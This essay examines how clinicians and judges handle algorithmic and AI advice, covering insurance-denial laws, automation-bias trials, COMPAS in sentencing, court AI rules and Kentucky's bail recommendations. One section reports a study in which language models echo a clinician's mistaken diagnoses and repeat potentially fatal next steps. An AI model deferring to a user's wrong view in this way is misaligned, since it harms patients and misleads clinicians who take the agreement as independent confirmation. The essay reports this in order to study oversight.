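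Cigna faces a similar suit over a system called PxDx. The complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors exercised judgment in almost none of the denials, even though a doctor was involved in each one.

### Laws that require a clinician to deny

In February 2024, federal officials told private Medicare plans that they may use software like nH Predict to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The plan has to consider the individual patient's condition.

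California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to state-regulated health plans and insurers. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software used in the review may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, so a tool that only compared a patient with six million others would probably not comply.

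Other states have since passed their own versions, and small differences in wording matter:

| State | In force from | Rule for denials on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the denial, even in part |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review the case individually and use independent medical judgment |

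Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an insurer could cite almost any additional reason for a denial. Arizona's comes closest to the European idea of meaningful human involvement, because a doctor who denied one claim a second could not plausibly say they had reviewed each one individually. All three laws restrict adverse decisions but let insurers automate approvals, whereas under EU and UK law an automated approval of a benefit can also count as a decision.

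These state laws would not have helped Lokken, because federal law generally overrides state rules on how private Medicare plans handle coverage. States also cannot regulate many large employers' health plans.

### AI in therapy

Illinois adopted a similar rule for psychotherapy in August 2025. A licensed therapist there may use AI to draft a treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation, but must review and approve it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently. The state also forbids AI to conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even with a therapist's approval.

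Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, is stricter about advice. It bars mental health professionals from using AI to provide care directly to patients. They may use it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping records, and they must check that the records are accurate. The law also bars companies from offering AI systems designed to provide mental health care. The AMA has asked Congress for national limits on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness, with FDA review when their output amounts to clinical care, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026).

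## How do clinicians respond when the advice is wrong?

Rules that leave the decision to a clinician assume that the clinician will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on chatbots, including how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference sources, or both. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

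The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six vignettes, but the first group received flawed advice on only three. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores on those three by about 28 points.

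The score depended heavily on the physician's top diagnosis. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* gave 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and one for each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list. The plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) had given the top diagnosis at most two points. Physicians with flawed advice also did worse when the top diagnosis was scored separately, at 76.1% against 90.5%, so the main result doesn't depend on the weighting alone.

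This trial closely resembles advisory use because the participants were doctors rather than novices, had about 12 minutes for each case, and could ignore the chatbot. Only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers meant the errors to be subtle but ones a trained doctor could spot. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the gap between them reflects the errors, not the presence of AI. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce doctors' deference to AI.

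### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The FDA's answer to this problem is to give clinicians the basis for a recommendation so that they can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what doctors do with that kind of material. The researchers built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

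The physicians' accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%. Both depended heavily on how the physicians had judged the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
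|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citations looked unhelpful, the physicians almost always kept their correct answers. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers. They often failed to notice that a passage about the right disease or drug didn't contain the fact needed to answer the question.

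They had good reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting apparent support corrected 93 answers and made 15 wrong. This helps on average, but it gives little protection when a confident wrong answer comes with a plausible source.

The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The researchers also did not randomise which answers had convincing citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and physicians it had already persuaded may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. If so, the rating would be partly a result of deference rather than its cause.

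The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so second thoughts could explain some of the gain. They seem to explain little, because physicians corrected none of the 44 decisions on which both they and CORA were wrong at first. With CORA's help, physicians still did no better than CORA alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared physicians with a chatbot working alone.

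The results partly support the FDA's approach and partly undercut it. Physicians who found the evidence unconvincing used it to reject bad advice, but those who found it convincing were easier to mislead, even though they had read the passages.

### Mammograms and biased models

Researchers had seen similar deference before chatbots reached the clinic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

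Those drops compare wrong advice with right advice, so they include the help that right advice gave as well as the damage that wrong advice did. The AI system was also simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, came closer to practice by using a commercial product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers caught a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. These misses were omission errors, like those of Skitka's students.

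The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. This may be because the marks came with scores, and readers can find a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that the AI marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it.

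Eye-tracking showed that readers looking at the missed cancers fixated 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses this difference to explain the misses, writing that the visual search "contracted". That seems too strong, because over a 25-second reading the difference is less than one fixation, which hardly accounts for a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at the same spots and judged them differently. They all did the unaided reading first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of AI from that of a second reading.

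Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had already tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models. Biased predictions alone lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and biased predictions with explanations lowered it by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

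The explanations were images showing which features the model had used, and they often revealed its fault. One highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why a patient can't breathe, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour thought clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. Chanda and colleagues' results give this some support, since their physicians could read the cited text, which is easier to dispute than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, and they rejected most wrong answers that the text didn't support.

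### A trial in which wrong advice did little damage

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases from microscope slides with and without an AI prediction, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. A pathologist who had been right without AI adopted a wrong prediction in only 12 of the 5,264 readings with AI (0.2%).

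In the same trial, the AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them (77.5%). But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so on those tasks, whenever the pathologist and the AI were both wrong, they necessarily gave the same answer.

It is fairer to count only the readings in which pathologists started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. They kept their answer in 22 of 34 such readings, almost exactly the same rate as the dermatology physicians.

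| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with AI | 736 | 5,264 |
| AI wrong | 92 (12.5%) | 120 (2.3%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right without it | 48 (6.5%) | 34 (0.6%) |
| Of those, doctor kept the right answer | 31 (65%) | 22 (65%) |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of all decisions | 17 (2.3%) | 12 (0.2%) |

The pathologists were no better at resisting wrong advice. They lost fewer right answers because the AI contradicted a right answer about a tenth as often. The numbers are small, so the close match in the fourth row is partly luck. The designs also differ, because the pathologists read unaided four weeks before or after reading with the AI, not moments before. Still, a low rate of harm reflects the software's accuracy more than the doctors' vigilance.

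The model was not that accurate on every task. In a separate part of the research, it predicted from the primary tumour whether a lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. If pathologists gave up correct answers at the same rate on this task, the harm would not be rare.

Making the pathologists more suspicious could also have backfired. In 797 readings, the AI was right and the pathologist had been wrong without it. The pathologists corrected 473 of these and stayed wrong in the other 324. They therefore missed 27 times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

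Evidence from ordinary clinics is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, compared notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is some evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

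### Why doctors catch some errors and miss others

Expertise helps clinicians resist some kinds of AI error, but not all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries, and some scans carried false AI findings. In 30 readings of those scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times without AI but only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Yet the veteran mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them too.

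False alarms are easier to check than misses, which probably explains much of this contrast. A false alarm points to a spot on the image, so an expert can look there and disagree. When the AI marks nothing, the expert has to search the whole image without its help.

Inexperienced doctors also gain the most from good advice. In the pathology trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among junior pathologists and by 4.4 among senior ones. Pesapane cites another 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Hospitals short of specialists may therefore have the strongest case for buying such software, though they may also have the fewest people able to spot its mistakes.

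How plausible an error looks matters for experts and novices alike. Qazi and colleagues planted subtle errors, and the most damaging of CORA's wrong answers came with a passage on the right topic. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be plausible. If so, the share of errors that doctors catch could fall even as patients become safer overall.

The experiments with many errors may understate how much physicians defer to AI advice, because a physician who spots one bad recommendation has reason to distrust the next. In routine use, a physician might go weeks without spotting one.

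### Advice that repeats the clinician's own mistake

In the experiments so far, the advice did not depend on what the doctor thought. A chatbot's advice often does, because doctors tend to mention their own theory when they ask for a second opinion.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) simulated such exchanges using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. Each version first listed possible diagnoses by itself. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

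When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o, the model used in the Pakistani trial, dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. An expert's list raised the average by 20.4 points, but that list contained the correct diagnosis, so some of the improvement was copying.

The misleading lists also proposed next steps that could harm the patient, and independent clinicians graded how serious the harm might be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps they judged could lead to death. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest repeated 11.1%. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs cut the average for these potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost diagnostic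 accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it.

A doctor in this position may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own view. The usual measures of reliance would miss this, because the doctor has no reason to change an answer.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Rejecting wrong advice takes skill, and doctors might lose that skill if software does much of the looking for them. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three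 months after.

The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics give several reasons to doubt that this shows lost skill. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the ability but grown used to waiting for a prompt, which would matter just as much as lost skill when they worked without AI but should be easier to reverse. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Following one over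 the same six months would have helped to rule out a busier winter as the cause.

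## What may judges do with risk scores and chatbots?

The leading American decision on advisory software in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the state's corrections department gave the judge a background report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: offending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

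The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

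Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him, and that they took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of this. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). The court also said that a judge could use group data and still reach an individual sentence by weighing other factors. It found that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on it. The point about checking the answers is the least convincing, because Loomis could confirm the number of arrests but not how much each one had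 added to his score, or whether it should have.

### Considering a score without relying on it

The court let judges consider COMPAS scores within limits. A judge may use a score to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

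These limits are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes, partly from a score, that supervision in the community would be unsafe will usually choose prison, so the score contributes to a decision it is not supposed to determine. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The difference is how much weight the judge gives the score, which nobody else can observe.

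Loomis's sentence stood largely because the trial judge said at a later hearing that it would have been exactly the same without the risk scores. Whether the scores changed the sentence is the right question, but the judge was defending a sentence already imposed and, unlike a participant in a judge-advisor experiment, had not recorded an answer before seeing the advice.

The court also required any future report containing a COMPAS assessment to warn the judge that:

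- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
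- COMPAS was intended for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that these warnings don't tell a judge how much to discount a score. If a defendant scores 8 out of 10, the warnings give the judge reason to doubt the score but no way to tell whether 7 or 4 would be fairer. The warning about minority offenders also doesn't convey how serious the criticism was. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis.

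The comment also discusses anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgments towards a number they have seen, even when the evidence behind it is weak. A judge who sees a high score may impose a longer sentence without noticing the score's effect, so even an honest assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's justices struggled to understand COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief about it.

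The best defence of the ruling is that judges predict reoffending with or without software, and their intuition is no easier to inspect than software protected as a trade secret. Judges in several states have also often departed from such scores. The evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A 2010 California study found that its general reoffending scale met the conventional standard for accuracy, but its violence scale did not.

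A judge also doesn't need the formula to decide how far to discount a score. A local study of how often people with a score of 8 went on to reoffend would provide much of the information needed, and Northpointe could keep the formula secret. Wisconsin had no such study, which made the warning about validation more serious than the one about secrecy.

### UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courts

A chatbot can do far more of a judge's work than COMPAS can. It can summarise the file, search for precedents and draft the ruling, including the reasons. Appeal courts read those reasons partly to find out whether the judge thought the case through, and reasons written by a chatbot are much weaker evidence of that.

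UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, surveyed judges, prosecutors and lawyers from 96 countries in 2023. It found that 44% used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their work, but only 9% had received training or guidelines from their institution, as reported in Tse (2024), *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments*. Because the figures include lawyers and prosecutors, they don't show how many judges used AI. Respondents mostly used it to find legal documents and help with drafting, not to make decisions, according to Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*.

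UNESCO launched its Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals on 4 December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles and recommendations for both court systems and individual judges. They are not binding. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules. They place human judgment at the centre of judicial decisions and call for "meaningful human oversight" and clear responsibility for the use of AI.

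UNESCO's guidelines oppose delegating judicial functions to AI and, according to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, also oppose letting automated systems have "decisive influence" over decisions. The second rule is stricter, because a judge who signs every ruling but always adopts the software's draft would meet only the first. Like the SCHUFA test, it depends on how people use the output. A court system can apply it only if it knows how its judges work, and the guidelines recommend that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI.

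### Colombia's ChatGPT case

In January 2023 a Colombian labour judge upheld an order exempting an autistic boy from fees for his health care, and copied answers from ChatGPT into the ruling. The country's constitutional court then examined whether the judge or the chatbot had decided the case. Its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024) found no violation of due process, because the judge had decided the case before using ChatGPT. The court inferred this mainly from the structure of the ruling, which set out the law, the precedent and the outcome before the chatbot's answers.

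That is weak evidence, because a judge can consult a chatbot first and still put its answers last in the ruling. As in *Loomis*, the ruling stood because the software had supposedly made no difference, and nobody had an independent record of what the judge thought before using it.

The constitutional court still criticised the labour judge for disclosing too little about the use of ChatGPT and for including information from it that was not entirely accurate. It also set rules for other judges, which the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the body that administers Colombia's courts, summarises in a guide. A decision made by AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid. Judges who use AI must tell the parties, explain what the tool can and can't do, and identify where its output appears in the decision. They may ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information, but not how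 to resolve a case.

Describing the law can come very close to deciding a case. Whether the law exempts autistic children from health care fees is a descriptive question, but in this case the answer nearly settles the dispute.

### What other courts forbid

Brazilian judges have more freedom to use chatbots and less to use risk scores. In *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), the CNJ, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, allows generative AI to support a decision if the judge guides, checks and reviews its work. But courts may not base any part of their reasoning for a decision on tools that predict reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. A Brazilian judge therefore probably couldn't cite a COMPAS score as the judge in Loomis's case did.

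The High Court of Kerala in India adopted an AI policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. *Bench and Bot* (Jhalnia, 2025) quotes its central rule, that AI may not be used "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment". Judges may use approved tools for research, translation and summaries. Breaches can lead to disciplinary action, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*. Jhalnia points out that the policy doesn't bind the High Court itself, though high court judges have also experimented with AI. The High Court of Punjab and Haryana, for example, used ChatGPT in a bail case.

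The table also includes a December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, the October 2025 revision of guidance for judges in England and Wales, and interim guidance that the US federal judiciary circulated in July 2025.

| Rule | What it forbids or warns against | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, T-323 | Replacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or decision; asking a general chatbot how to resolve a case | Disclosure to the parties; checking of all output |
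| Brazil, Resolution 615 | AI as an autonomous decision-maker; predictions of reoffending as grounds for a decision | Support for decisions; automatic logging; disclosure in the ruling is optional |
| Kerala policy | Using AI to reach findings or judgments; unapproved tools | Human checking and detailed audit logs |
| China, 2022 opinion | AI deciding in place of a judge | AI output as a reference only; users may stop using AI at any time |
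| England and Wales guidance | Advises against chatbots for legal research and analysis; no confidential information in public chatbots | Personal responsibility for anything issued in the judge's name; no general duty to disclose |
| US interim guidance | Warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases | Independent checking of all output; judges consider whether to disclose |

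All six leave the decision with the judge, but a judge can meet that requirement just by signing. Colombia and Kerala go further by restricting what judges may use the software for. These limits protect better against anchoring, because a judge who never asks for an answer can't be swayed by one. They are also harder to enforce, since a judge can consult a chatbot privately. Brazil's logs should help when judges use the court's own system, but they depend more on honest reporting when judges pay for their own subscriptions.

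Colombia requires disclosure of AI use so that people can contest it. In Brazil, courts must tell the public that they use AI and that its proposals are advisory, but each judge chooses whether to mention AI in a ruling. So an auditor may be able to find out that a chatbot helped draft a judgment when the losing party can't.

Checking also takes some of the time AI saves. According to Jhalnia, Brazil's VICTOR system cut the time to screen an appeal from 44 minutes to five seconds. If a judge then spent 20 minutes checking each result, nearly half the saving would disappear. Colombia's constitutional court warned that a chatbot not specialised in Colombian law could even increase a judge's workload.

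### Two US orders withdrawn

Two federal judges in the United States withdrew error-filled decisions in July 2025, shortly before the interim guidance appeared. Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and cited statements by people who did not appear in its record.

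Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, released that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against office policy, and a law clerk of Wingate's had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft. Both offices released the drafts before completing their usual checks, and lawyers in the cases noticed the errors.

A rule requiring judges to check AI output would have added little here, because both offices already had a review process and skipped it. Wingate's remedy is more specific, requiring a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

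Two orders can't show how often such failures happen. Their errors were also the kind that opposing lawyers can most easily catch, because anyone can look up a quotation. If a chatbot's draft had cited real cases but given one too much weight, the lawyers might have appealed without suspecting AI was involved.

### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, openly lets AI draft the decision. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. Both sides must consent to its use. The system summarises their claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary. The system then analyses the dispute and drafts an award, the arbitrator's binding decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs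 the award.

MITRE calls this arrangement "consensual AI", meaning that the system decides and a human agrees, although the reviewer here can also rewrite the draft. Most of the court rules above would forbid a judge to work this way. The parties' consent largely resolves the objection about legitimacy, since two companies may reasonably choose a quick, cheap award over a hearing, whereas Loomis had no choice about COMPAS.

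The parties' consent doesn't make the award more accurate. They can correct the system's summary of their arguments, but only the human arbitrator checks the system's reasoning before the award becomes final. That review matters more than it would in a trial court, because American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include ordinary mistakes of law or fact.

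## Do judges follow recommendations they are free to reject?

The judge who sentenced Loomis said the COMPAS scores had made no difference. Nobody can check such a claim about a single case, but researchers can compare thousands of cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Much of this research concerns bail, where a judge takes a few minutes to decide whether an arrested person goes home or may have to wait in jail for trial. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Some individual studies found larger effects, and judges differ a great deal.

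### How a bail tool turns facts into advice

American judges often set money bail, a sum that a defendant must deposit to leave jail. In 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set it at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

Pretrial risk tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky used a checklist of 12 questions. The right-hand column below applies it to an invented defendant.

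| Risk factor | Points | Invented defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or a past failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 | 0 |
| Past failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 | 0 |
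| Misdemeanour convictions | 2 | 2 |
| Felony convictions | 1 | 0 |
| Convictions for violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer telephoned the judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. The invented defendant is a moderate risk, but would be a high risk if the officer had also failed to verify an income.

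Until June 2011 the judges received this prediction without advice on how to use it. A new state law then recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases, and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges had previously granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching their existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, whereas the law's applied to scores below 14. The legislature wanted more releases, and could have set a much stricter cut-off using the same predictions.

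Judges could easily reject the recommendation. They had to give the officer a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

### Kentucky's shift towards leniency

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the whole reform found that judges set money bail less often at first, then moved back towards their old habits. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tool. Judges can become more lenient without jailing many fewer people, because some of those they excuse from money bail would have paid it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the tool also increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

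Stevenson's results cover everything the law changed. The law introduced the recommendation and also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright tried to isolate the recommendation's effect using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same.

The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. It barely changed among high-risk defendants. Some of the rise might have come from judges who had been ignoring the risk level and now had to hear it. Albright compared defendants just on either side of each cut-off to find out how much.

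| Difference in lenient bail rates at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low versus moderate risk (same recommendation for both) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate versus high risk (recommendation for moderate only) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, only the label changes. The difference in lenient bail rates there was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points of the change at the higher cut-off to the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants just above that cut-off received lenient bail, this is an increase of 30–40%.

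As another check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed software to see that these people were low-risk, but the share given lenient bail rose in this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

The main weakness is the short baseline, since Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The data also stop two years after the law, so they can't show how long the effect lasted.

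### How a recommendation gives a judge cover

Information about a defendant's risk should have changed very little by itself, because most judges already knew the risk level. Albright argues that the recommendation affected their decisions because it also reduced the blame they would face if a release went wrong.

Judges' mistakes are visible in only one direction. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. If the judge sets bail that a person can't pay, nobody learns whether that person would have behaved well at home. In Albright's model, a judge who wants to avoid criticism sets money bail when

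$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times \text{cost of blame} > P(\text{jail}) \times \text{cost of jailing}$$

The left side is the expected loss from lenient bail, and the right side is the expected loss from money bail, which only sometimes keeps a person in jail.

Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance of misconduct and would receive 10 units of blame if it occurred. Lenient bail then has an expected cost of 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would carry a penalty of 3 units for the judge, so its expected cost is 1.5 and the judge chooses it. Then the legislature recommends lenient bail. The judge can now point to the recommendation if misconduct occurs, which reduces the blame from 10 units to 6. The expected cost of lenient bail falls to 1.2, so the judge chooses it, despite still seeing a 20% chance of misconduct.

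The cover that advice provides can also push judges towards detention, because a judge who releases someone against advice is more exposed to blame than one who received no advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The algorithm was no more accurate in election season, but a mistake could do more harm to a judge's prospects then.

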